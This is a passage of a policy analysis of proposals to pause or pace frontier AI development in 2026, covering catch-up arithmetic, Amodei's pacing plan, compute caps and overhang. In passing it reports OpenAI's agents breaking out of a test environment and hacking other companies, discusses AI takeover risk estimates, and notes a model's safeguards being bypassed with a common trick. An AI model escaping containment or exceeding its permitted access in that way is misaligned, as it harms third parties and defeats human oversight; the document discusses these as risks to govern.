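A simple model shows why this share matters. Suppose a follower is *g* months behind, meaning the leader took *g* months to cover the distance between them. If the leader halts and the follower continues alone at a fraction *s* of the leader's former pace, the follower catches up after *g*/*s* months.

The earlier estimate of 3.1 months used a lag of 4.4 months and an *s* of 1.41. That *s* was above 1 because Mozilla found open models improving faster than closed ones. If the follower had only been matching the leader's pace, *s* would be 1 minus the share of its progress that disappears when the leader stops. With a lag of eight months, a follower that lost 15% of its progress would catch up in 9.4 months, and one that lost 43% would take 14 months. These percentages are the two shares for distillation from Leech's estimate. They only illustrate the arithmetic,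 since Leech was not estimating how fast Moonshot would advance alone.

In the next table, the lag is still eight months. The last row shows what happens if the leader withholds its new models but keeps training at full speed.

| | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader halts: months until the follower draws level | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Leader halts: months until the follower is six months' progress ahead | 14 | 28 | 56 |
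| Leader only withholds releases: gap after a year, in months of the leader's progress | 8 | 14 | 17 |

If the leader only withholds releases, followers have no new models to learn from, and any follower slower than the leader falls further behind. The public wouldn't see the gap grow. With *s* at 0.5, the follower would match the leader's last public model after 16 months and might seem to have caught up, but the leader's hidden models would be 16 months' progress ahead. mtslive sees withholding releases as a way to slow the public frontier and keep the American lead. But it isn't a pause in AI development, because the leader's models keep becoming more capable inside the company. Models can also cause harm without being released, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies.

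If a leader halts training but keeps selling its best model, followers can keep distilling from it. Suppose this lets a follower match the leader's old pace until it is three months behind, after which it must continue alone. With *s* at 0.5, it would catch up after 5 + 3/0.5 = 11 months instead of 16. With *s* at 0.25, it would take 17 months instead of 32. A leader that wants a long pause therefore has good reason to restrict access to its best model as well.

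The leader could also slow down without stopping. If it continued at a fraction *r* of its old pace, the follower would need *g*/(*s* − *r*) months to catch up, and would never catch up if *r* were at least *s*. With *s* at 0.5, a leader moving at a quarter of its old pace would keep its lead for 32 months, twice as long as if it had stopped.

In reality, *s* would change over time. It could fall as followers ran out of methods to copy and needed larger training runs. It could also rise if governments outside the pause invested more or researchers moved to their countries.

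### Passing a halted frontier

Catching up with the leaders is easier than passing them, because a follower beyond the old frontier has no one to copy. Epoch AI concludes that a follower can pass the leaders only through its own innovations, and doubts that developers with a tenth of the compute can innovate faster than those at the frontier. But this argument is about leaders who are still advancing. If they stopped, any further progress a follower made on its own would eventually take it past them, even if it innovated more slowly than they once did.

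Followers might also innovate more once they were in front. Mowshowitz believes that China follows closely behind the United States by choice, as a sensible strategy for a country with less compute. If so, Chinese companies' past reliance on American models is weak evidence of what they could do on their own. MiniMax and Z.ai already use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they would not have to build a research program from nothing. China's government might also invest more heavily if it had a chance to take the lead, and Epoch AI sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the government is becoming more interested in highly capable AI.

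Mowshowitz still expects moving from following to leading to be difficult and expensive, and to take a while even if the United States fully paused. In the toy model, suppose a follower starts eight months behind, advances at a quarter of the leader's old pace until it catches up, and then doubles its speed. It would take 32 months to catch up and another 12 to get six months' progress ahead, or 44 months in all. Without the acceleration, it would take 56.

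## Slowing down by spending a lead

A leader that slows down without its rivals' agreement can do so only until they catch up. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when one company does this alone. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every American frontier company slow down in a similar way. He rejects a pause but argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to move more slowly.

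### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July break-out of OpenAI's agents. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

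In the September essay, Amodei also explains why he thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Today's models give them plenty to study in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

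The plan has three steps, which can overlap:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
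3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, but the second depends on how far American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argues democracies can slow down only by the amount of this lead. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects the projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and says that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

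*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published on November 30, 2026, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. It adds that Anthropic would stop if the company came to believe otherwise. The essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

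The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help improve future frontier models. Older models could still help with research. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve alignment and the security of its weights, and that it is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

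### How much delay a lead can pay for

Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Epoch AI's average of seven months is near the bottom of that range.

The toy model of catching up can be extended to show how much delay such a lead allows. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is *D* months away at the leader's old pace. The follower is *g* months behind and moves at a fraction *s* of that pace, so it needs (*D* + *g*)/*s* months to reach the dangerous level. The leader would have needed *D* months. The longest delay it can accept without arriving second is therefore:

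(*D* + *g*)/*s* − *D* months

If the follower keeps up the leader's old pace, *s* is 1 and the longest delay is *g*, which is Amodei's limit. A slower follower allows a longer delay. The table gives the longest delay, in months, when the dangerous level is a year away.

| Lead | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.75 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 | 15 | 28 |
| 12 months | 12 | 20 | 36 |
| 24 months | 24 | 36 | 60 |

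These figures leave no margin for error, since both sides would arrive on the same day.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. A lead of six to twelve months provides at most one if the follower keeps pace. The plan therefore depends on China slowing down too, or on the lead growing.

### What the waiting periods would buy

The day after the sequel came out, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of each measure. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delays to two milestones.

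| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The uncertainty around the medians is also large.

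The six-week pretraining delay has even less effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates more simply that if humanity is six generations of Claude away from losing control, six 14-day waits would delay that loss by 84 days, even if nothing else advances during the waits. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, and objects that it will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same.

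All these delays are shorter than six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of the lead. A Chinese developer advancing at the pace American developers kept before the delay would still be behind when it ended, so the spread of capabilities is a weak objection to these measures. But even the 60 to 90-day wait would provide less than half of the year or two that Amodei wants.

### Limiting research instead

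A longer delay would require stronger limits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. This also leaves more compute for safety work.

They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development) by about a year. They don't expect this to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

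A one-year delay is longer than an eight-month lead. But Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI improves, compute increasingly substitutes for researchers, so this advantage should become more valuable.

As a rough estimate based on Larsen and Dean's example, reducing the research share from 64% to 15% would leave the United States with 9 × 15/64, or about 2.1, times as much research compute as China, if Chinese developers kept their share at 64%. But American companies don't share their chips. If three companies each had a third of the American total, each would have only about 0.7 times as much research compute as a Chinese project that pooled all of China's supply. Parrack lists pooling among the possible objections, along with a failure of export controls. On these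 numbers, the United States could accept a 15% cap while Chinese companies compete with each other, but the cap would be risky if China combined their compute in a single national project.

A cap on research compute also takes effect immediately, while a waiting period before new models may do AI research matters more as AI does more of the research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get each new model before the company could use it to build the next one.

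Either rule needs inspectors. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break a waiting period by running its new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei considered a limit on research compute in September but now prefers having a government agency block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He argues that this would reward companies for making their models safer.

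In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares this kind of approach to braking only when the car is near a cliff. Thieves could steal a company's research methods before it had built any dangerous model. Nobody knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe, so Westover expects companies under pressure to carry on with official approval. Thresholds also make it hard to budget a lead, because nobody can know in advance how long a model will stay blocked.

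Some safety work might not use up any of the lead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the extra compute for safety comes from customers, the company's capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the model, shifting compute from customers to safety early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the baseline case, and from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous world. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point in either case.

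Those results depend on Gan's assumption about how much safety research achieves, and on a limit to how much service customers may lose. They suggest that a company could begin reducing the risk without worrying about followers, but a 51% chance of catastrophe is still enormous.

### Building a longer lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) claims that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It attributes the current short lead to distillation and gaps in export controls. At the time, US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

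Anthropic wants the government to close these gaps, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and make large-scale distillation clearly illegal. It expects a chip shortage to hold Chinese developers back more as models do more of the research.

The paper supports its figure of 12 to 24 months with evidence about chip supplies rather than a calculation, but the toy model gives the Chinese slowdown required. If the lead starts at eight months and American companies continue at full speed for two years, the lead grows by 24 × (1 − *s*) months. For the lead to reach 12 months, Chinese developers would have to slow to 83% of the American pace, and for it to reach 24 months, to 33%.

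The lower figure seems plausible. It would require Chinese developers to lose about a sixth of their pace, and Leech attributed 15% of Kimi K3's outsized benchmark gains to distillation alone. Losing two-thirds would probably also require a severe chip shortage.

Both calculations assume that the leader does not slow down while it builds its lead. If American companies moved at half speed for those two years and Chinese developers at a third of full speed, the lead would grow only from eight months to twelve. The longer lead would also come late, because it is a scenario for 2028 and Amodei fears dangerous swarms of agents by 2027. Export controls can help support a slowdown that starts now, but most of their benefit would come later.

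Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's answer to worries about China, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to strengthen export controls. Mowshowitz agrees with the answer on China but considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

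The AI Futures Project shares mtslive's view that slowing American developers might slow Chinese ones too, and adds that the methods available for Chinese companies to steal would be worse. If so, a slowdown would shrink the American lead by less time than the slowdown lasts.

### Pausing first and negotiating

The AI Futures Project does not think any likely lead would be long enough. Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. The reply proposes a different order of events:

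1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing to China. It also looks for ways to slow China down.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, the lead Anthropic hopes for could be long enough. If it takes five years, the only entry in the table above that would be long enough is a two-year lead over a follower moving at half speed.

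The AI Futures Project's August proposals illustrate how much risk might remain under a purely American slowdown. In their example, AI developed at full speed takes a year and a half to go from automating all coding to beating top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A limit on risk might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month.

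At that rate, the total reaches 40% in about 17 months, since 1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) is about 0.40. Over 30 months it would be about 60%. A slowdown therefore needs to lower the risk in each month, because a longer dangerous period with the same monthly risk would raise the total.

Pausing first also uses up the lead that the fallback depends on. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position. A six-month pause would reduce an eight-month lead to two months if the follower continued at full speed, or to five if it moved at half speed. If the talks failed, the leader would have little time left to go slowly. A deadline for the talks would limit the loss, but it could encourage China to wait. The pause is worthwhile only if it makes an agreement considerably more likely.

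### A gift to China?

Other critics think that even Amodei's plan goes too far. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Donald Trump, who had posted repeatedly on social media that week about winning in AI. But if the slowdown is shorter than the lead, China narrows the gap without taking first place. How much the narrower gap matters depends on how valuable the lead is.

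Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in AI models would give either country military dominance. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots and factories. A model that designs better drones is of little use without minerals, energy and trained soldiers. To matter in a war, an advantage would have to work reliably, at scale, and despite countermeasures.

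Anthropic accepts part of this. Its May paper says that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and security services. But the paper also says that a government could use some new military capabilities within weeks. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. So a lead of a few months is worth more in hacking than in manufacturing, because an attacker can exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it.

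The paper also supports the premise that followers are less careful. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are evidence of weaker protection against misuse, but they are less useful for judging which country would be better at keeping control of superintelligence.

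Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's first essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes the same systems would obey their governments. Being first to build these systems has little military value if nobody can control them.

### Export controls and a later agreement

Export controls might make an agreement with China easier. Anthropic argues that talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, because it then has more influence. A long lead would also make Chinese cheating less dangerous, since China would have further to go to catch up. In a close race, both governments might be reluctant to regulate at all.

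They might also make conflict more likely, because a growing American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might act if it believed American companies were close to AI that matches people across most mental work. It could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

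A country with a comfortable lead also has less reason to compromise. If the United States tightened controls while pausing its own research, China might read the pause as a tactic, which would weaken the signal Lifland wants to send.

Export controls are more likely to bring China to an agreement if they are open to negotiation. The United States could offer an agreement first and threaten tighter controls if China refused, or it could tighten them now and say what would lift them. The first option leaves gaps in the controls during the talks, while the second extends the lead sooner. Either would give China something to gain by agreeing. Amodei's plan is to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Those controls would lengthen the lead, but without an offer to ease them, China would have little reason to accept limits of its own.

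### Commercial interests and the response in Washington

Anthropic would benefit from limits on its Chinese competitors, but a slowdown that applied to every company would also help it by keeping the leader in front. In September, Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

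The delay has not obviously hurt the company. ABC News reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, and that its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes.

Supporters and opponents have interests too. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both endorsed the September essay, and Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes its money selling chips, has opposed Amodei on China and open models all year. Parekh observes that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas capability thresholds would not. Larsen and Dean's cap would reduce demand less, because it moves compute to customers and safety research instead of leaving it idle.

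OpenAI published its own essay hours after Amodei's sequel and disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. It called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but mentioned no role for government or means of enforcement.

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) writes that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. Any slowdown law will need Trump's signature unless Congress can override a veto.

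## What builds up during a pause, and what happens when it ends

An overhang of unused chips, methods and money could build up even if every developer stopped at the same time. Critics of a pause fear that developers would use all of it as soon as the pause ended and make several years of progress within months.

### Chips, methods and money

During a pause, chips become cheaper and more numerous, researchers find better methods that nobody has yet tried in a large training run, and companies keep the money they would have spent on such runs. Only the money can be saved up in the ordinary sense. A chip that stands idle for a year doesn't store a year of computing, but having more chips lets developers do more computing per day once the pause ends.

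Scott Alexander set out the standard argument on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, using the example of a six-month pause. Such a pause might slow research into methods very slightly, because researchers would have fewer big models to test ideas on, but it wouldn't slow hardware progress. Afterwards, companies would rush to build models that used everything they had missed, so six months of gradual progress would come in one jump. Gradual progress seems safer because people can find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before more powerful ones appear.

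Belrose relied more heavily on the argument, and thought that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps, which leave researchers little time to find and correct problems in a new system. Belrose also noted that most pause proposals leave hardware research alone, since people use the same kinds of chips for games and science. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Even existing models would improve, because cheaper inference lets a model try many answers, compare them and check its work.

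Other technologies may be a poor guide to how large an overhang AI would build up. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, expects that many technologies never develop a hardware overhang because their progress is limited by research into the technology itself. AI might instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier developers pause.

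### The size of the jump

Suppose nobody makes a large training run for two years. Methods improve threefold a year, close to the 2.8-fold rate in a 2024 estimate that Carlsmith cites. The computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, about the rate Belrose used. After two years, the same budget buys this much more effective compute:

3² × 1.3² = 9 × 1.69 ≈ 15 times

Developers who had never paused would also have had 15 times as much by then. If they trained a new model every six months, they would have got there in four steps, about doubling each time. In this example, the pause replaces those four steps with one large one, so nobody gets any experience with the three models in between. The AI that follows the pause is no more powerful than the world would have had anyway.

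If research slows during the pause, the end point is lower as well. Suppose methods improve at half the usual speed, about 1.7-fold (√3) a year, so that two years bring one year's usual gain. The first run after the pause then has about 5 times (3 × 1.69) the old effective compute. Without a pause, developers would have reached that level after about 14 months, so the pause has delayed AI by about ten months even after the jump.

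Both examples hold the budget fixed, but companies have also been buying more chips every year. The table adds two cases on the assumption that the computing power available for one run triples each year, as chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them.

| During the two-year pause | First run after the pause | No pause, after the same two years | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, research at full speed | 15 times | 15 times, in steps of 2 | None |
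| Fixed budget, research at half speed | 5 times | 15 times, in steps of 2 | 10 months |
| Growing chip stock, research at full speed | 81 times | 81 times, in steps of 3 | None |
| Growing chip stock, both chips and research at half speed | 9 times | 81 times, in steps of 3 | 12 months |

In every row, the run after the pause is a bigger step than any step without one, but it never goes beyond where developers would have been without a pause. A developer could go further by putting the saved budgets of all four missed runs into one, which would raise the top row's figure from 15 times to about 61 times. However, that run would need four times as many chips or take four times as long. Investors might also spend more than before because the run promised more, according to felipecalerof in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026). Even so, felipecalerof expects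 capabilities to "snap back" only part of the way to where they would have been.

A commenter on the forum post *Against argument from overhang risk* got a much larger figure, about 32,000 times after three years. The commenter assumed three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, for a factor of 64. Better methods would contribute another factor of 64, and spending that doubled every year would contribute a factor of 8. Replacing the commenter's rates for chips and methods with those used above gives about 475 times. Both figures are for total growth over the three years, most of which would have happened without a pause too.

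The jump also depends on where a frontier-only pause sets its limit. If the limit equals the size of the largest past runs, developers can train new models of that size whenever methods improve, so only chips pile up unused. In the third row, the best model at the end of the pause would already have 9 times the old effective compute, and lifting the limit would multiply that by another 9 instead of 81. If the limit were a hundred times lower, the runs it allowed after two years would still have only 9% of the old frontier's effective compute, so lifting it would allow the full 81-fold jump.

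### A pause that is hard to lift

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a pause might never end. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Some of those restrictions might begin as temporary. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants.

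Barnett argues that overhang makes this outcome more likely. The longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump people expect when it ends. Because governments can see the jump coming, they may keep extending the pause or lift it only very slowly. Alexander, paraphrasing Barnett on Astral Codex Ten, writes that an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang disastrously, or need increasingly draconian international pressure to continue.

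The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed both dangers in a 2026 paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, and suggested another way a pause could drag on. People deciding whether to launch a powerful AI could keep putting it off, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but may think "not yet" every time the moment comes. Competition would normally end the delay, but a single international body with wide discretion over timing would have no competitors.

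Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly, while the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty that is still in force. Manheim doubted that a pause would stay in place once everyone agreed it was irrelevant, but accepted Barnett's argument that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade. Barnett's argument is strongest against a pause with no stated conditions for ending it, because officials then have to choose between extending it and releasing everything at once.

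### Whether chips and methods would keep coming

The main reply to the overhang argument is that a pause would also slow the build-up. *Against argument from overhang risk*, written in August 2023, says that making more capable AI requires chip research, chip factories, data centers, research into methods, and people entering the field. A pause would reduce demand for all of them. A sharp jump would be more plausible if the pause held back only one input while the rest grew at full speed.

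The post also objects that the argument gives more weight to a side effect of a pause than to its main effect, which is to buy time. Suppose dangerous AI is one year away and the pause lasts two years. Even if developers used up the entire overhang on the day the pause ended, dangerous AI would arrive a year later than without the pause.

Commenters doubted demand for chips would fall much. Nvidia also sells graphics cards to gamers, and customers would want more chips to run existing models. Hobbyists would keep finding ways to make small models faster. Because companies plan chips years ahead, cuts in hardware research would take a few years to begin. One commenter thought a pause on only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

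More recent figures support the commenters' view of such a pause. Final training runs use only about 10% of a company's research and development compute, according to felipecalerof. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute, so a ban on the final runs would free about 6% of its chips. The company could use those chips to run experiments or serve customers, and would have little reason to cancel its chip orders.

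However, much of today's spending on chips is a bet on future models. Companies are building and restarting nuclear power plants to supply data centers, which suggests that expectations about AI drive investment well beyond the chip industry. If investors expected a long ban on better models, they might stop funding this expansion. During a six-month pause, factories and orders already in progress would probably keep the total number of chips growing almost as fast as before. A pause of five or ten years would reduce demand more, but it would also leave more time for chips to accumulate.

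So the table's half-speed rows are optimistic for a short frontier-only pause. The full-speed rows are more accurate, once corrected for methods that developers can already use at the limit.

### How quickly developers could use it up

An overhang does the most harm if developers can use it up quickly. *Against argument from overhang risk* points out that if the last stretch before superintelligence takes only a couple of years, as some people expect, there is little slow progress to lose. A pause would then take away much of the time with advanced models only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The post argues that this is unlikely because many of the steps depend on earlier ones.

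A large run takes more than six months to prepare, by the 2023 estimate, and perhaps three months to complete. Many of the new methods would also be untested at scale, so a cautious company might not go straight to a model with 15 times the effective compute. If it trained the same four models as it would have without the pause, at three months each, it would take a year to make two years' progress.

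The reply is weaker for a frontier-only pause, since companies could use the time to collect data, write the software and test designs on smaller models without breaking the limit. With a fixed end date, they could have a training run ready to start as soon as the pause ended. Competition would also give each company a reason to skip the intermediate models. The delay after the pause would then be about as long as the training run.

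More chips would also allow developers to run more copies of a new model, including copies that do AI research. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs, each with its own size and rate of use. In the paper's model, if powerful AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency can greatly increase the top speed of the later takeoff. The takeoff would start with more AI researchers and more improvements left for them to find. Slowing human research makes the first step smaller but could make later steps faster.

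### Limiting chips and research too

A government could try to prevent the build-up by restricting chip production. One commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* preferred pausing the most advanced chip factories to pausing training, arguing that a factory that opens five years late can't make up the lost time the way software developers can. These restrictions would make the third row of the table more like the top one, since developers would no longer have a fast-growing stock of chips to draw on.

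Research is harder to limit. Carlsmith expects it to slow during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and fewer people would work on capabilities. But it would be very difficult for one country to verify that another had no secret research program, and Carlsmith considers the surveillance needed for high confidence frightening in itself. Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide halt that would limit research despite these problems, while a frontier-only pause would not limit it.

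Both measures have serious drawbacks. felipecalerof points out that preventing new chip factories would damage the economy, and that telling companies, start-ups and universities what they may research would be politically difficult. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a halt lasting decades, because over that time the overhang could put dangerous training runs within reach of small groups. For a pause of a year or two, raising the limit gradually at the end would probably do less harm.

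### Who would lead after the pause

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to limit hardware more directly, through a moratorium on building data centers. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* opposed the bill and pauses in general. Leicht thinks AI development has gone unusually well so far, and that a pause would put those favorable circumstances at risk.

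Leicht considers the current situation favorable for three reasons. First, there is little compute overhang, because developers have kept discovering methods that only just work on the available chips. To go further, they need visible data centers. Second, several private companies lead the field, which keeps any one company or government from controlling it. Third, democracies control most of the supply chain. If the United States paused by itself, chips, money and researchers would gather elsewhere. Leicht expects that a coalition worried about jobs, the environment and large technology companies will pass this kind of domestic pause and leave the international treaty for later.

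In reply, an advocate of a pause argued that its purpose is to use the time to improve the situation, not to gamble on a different one. The advocate also doubted that the present situation is good, since competition among several companies drives the race, and who controls the supply chain matters little if the race ends in extinction. The advocate considered compute overhang a minor concern compared with the acceleration once AI no longer needed people to do research. The advocate also expected the American national security establishment to oppose a unilateral pause, and the president either to veto it or to negotiate an international one.

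Leicht conceded the point about buying time was fair, but doubted that the AI industry would keep its present form through a pause. Investment would fall, and companies would use some of their chips for other things. Because everyone now knows that advanced AI is possible, determined groups would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones that a pause on large data centers wouldn't cover. Governments might lead the next attempt, and the United States might not be the first to take it seriously.

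Leicht's prediction about investment weakens the overhang argument. If investors stop paying for chips, fewer will pile up during the pause, but if they keep paying, the present companies are more likely to survive and lead afterwards. So a critic can't assume both the largest jump in capabilities and the greatest change in which companies lead. A data center moratorium would reduce the hardware overhang but raise the risk that other developers take the lead. A frontier-only pause would do the reverse, because companies could keep selling their existing models and improving them below the limit.

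A frontier-only pause would still narrow the leaders' advantage. If methods and chips improved at the rates in the top row of the table, a capability that required a $1 billion training run before the pause would require one costing about $66 million two years later, which many more followers could afford. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* predicted that new companies would learn what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already knew, then race them when the pause ended. The jump could then come from several developers at once, including some with much less experience of the most capable models.

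### Raising the limit in stages

Governments could let developers use up the overhang gradually. felipecalerof recommends limits that rise over time, at a rate officials can change, instead of a single pause. The essay focuses on a "critical window" just before AI becomes dangerous, the range of capabilities at which preparation does the most good. A six-month pause that ends before this window only postpones it. If developers are still using up the overhang when they enter the window, they pass through it faster than they would have without the pause. A slowdown helps most if it continues through the window.

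Belrose had doubts about this approach because, even during a gradual exit, the hardware that developers could legally use would improve faster than it would have without a pause.

The growing-stock example helps quantify Belrose's point about speed. Suppose a two-year frontier-only pause has left developers with enough chips for runs 9 times the size of the limit, and this amount keeps tripling each year. If officials then triple the limit every six months, it catches up with the available chips after two years. Until then, with methods also improving threefold a year, each six-month step multiplies effective compute by 3 × √3, or about 5.2, compared with 3 without a pause. Belrose is therefore right that a gradual exit speeds up progress, but a step of 5.2 is much smaller than the single step of 9 that developers would take if officials removed the limit at once.

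But the limit doesn't have to catch up. If officials tripled it only once a year, each six-month step would be 3 times, as before the pause, and AI would stay a year behind where it would have been. The overhang would remain, and developers could always train models 9 times as large as the law allowed. As felipecalerof notes, a larger overhang makes enforcement harder, because anyone who breaks the limit gains more, and more developers can afford to reach it. Governments therefore have to choose between faster progress after the pause and a stronger temptation to cheat.

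Carlsmith would tie each increase in the limit to evidence of safety. Developers would have to meet a standard before every new stage, rather than pause once and then resume the race. Within a single country, a regulator could examine a company's methods in confidence. This is harder between rival countries, because a developer might have to show its most valuable secrets to inspectors who could pass them to a competing country. A schedule based only on dates would avoid this problem, but the limit would rise whether or not the next models were safe.

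### Ending an international agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement might end. In its scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed a limit on training compute, but some weaker states have not. Finke distinguishes the conditions for raising the limit from those for ending the agreement, and expects a series of gradual increases.

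Past treaties provide few models for ending a pause. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for deciding that the agreement had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set out how a country could leave early.

Finke compares several possible conditions, including these:

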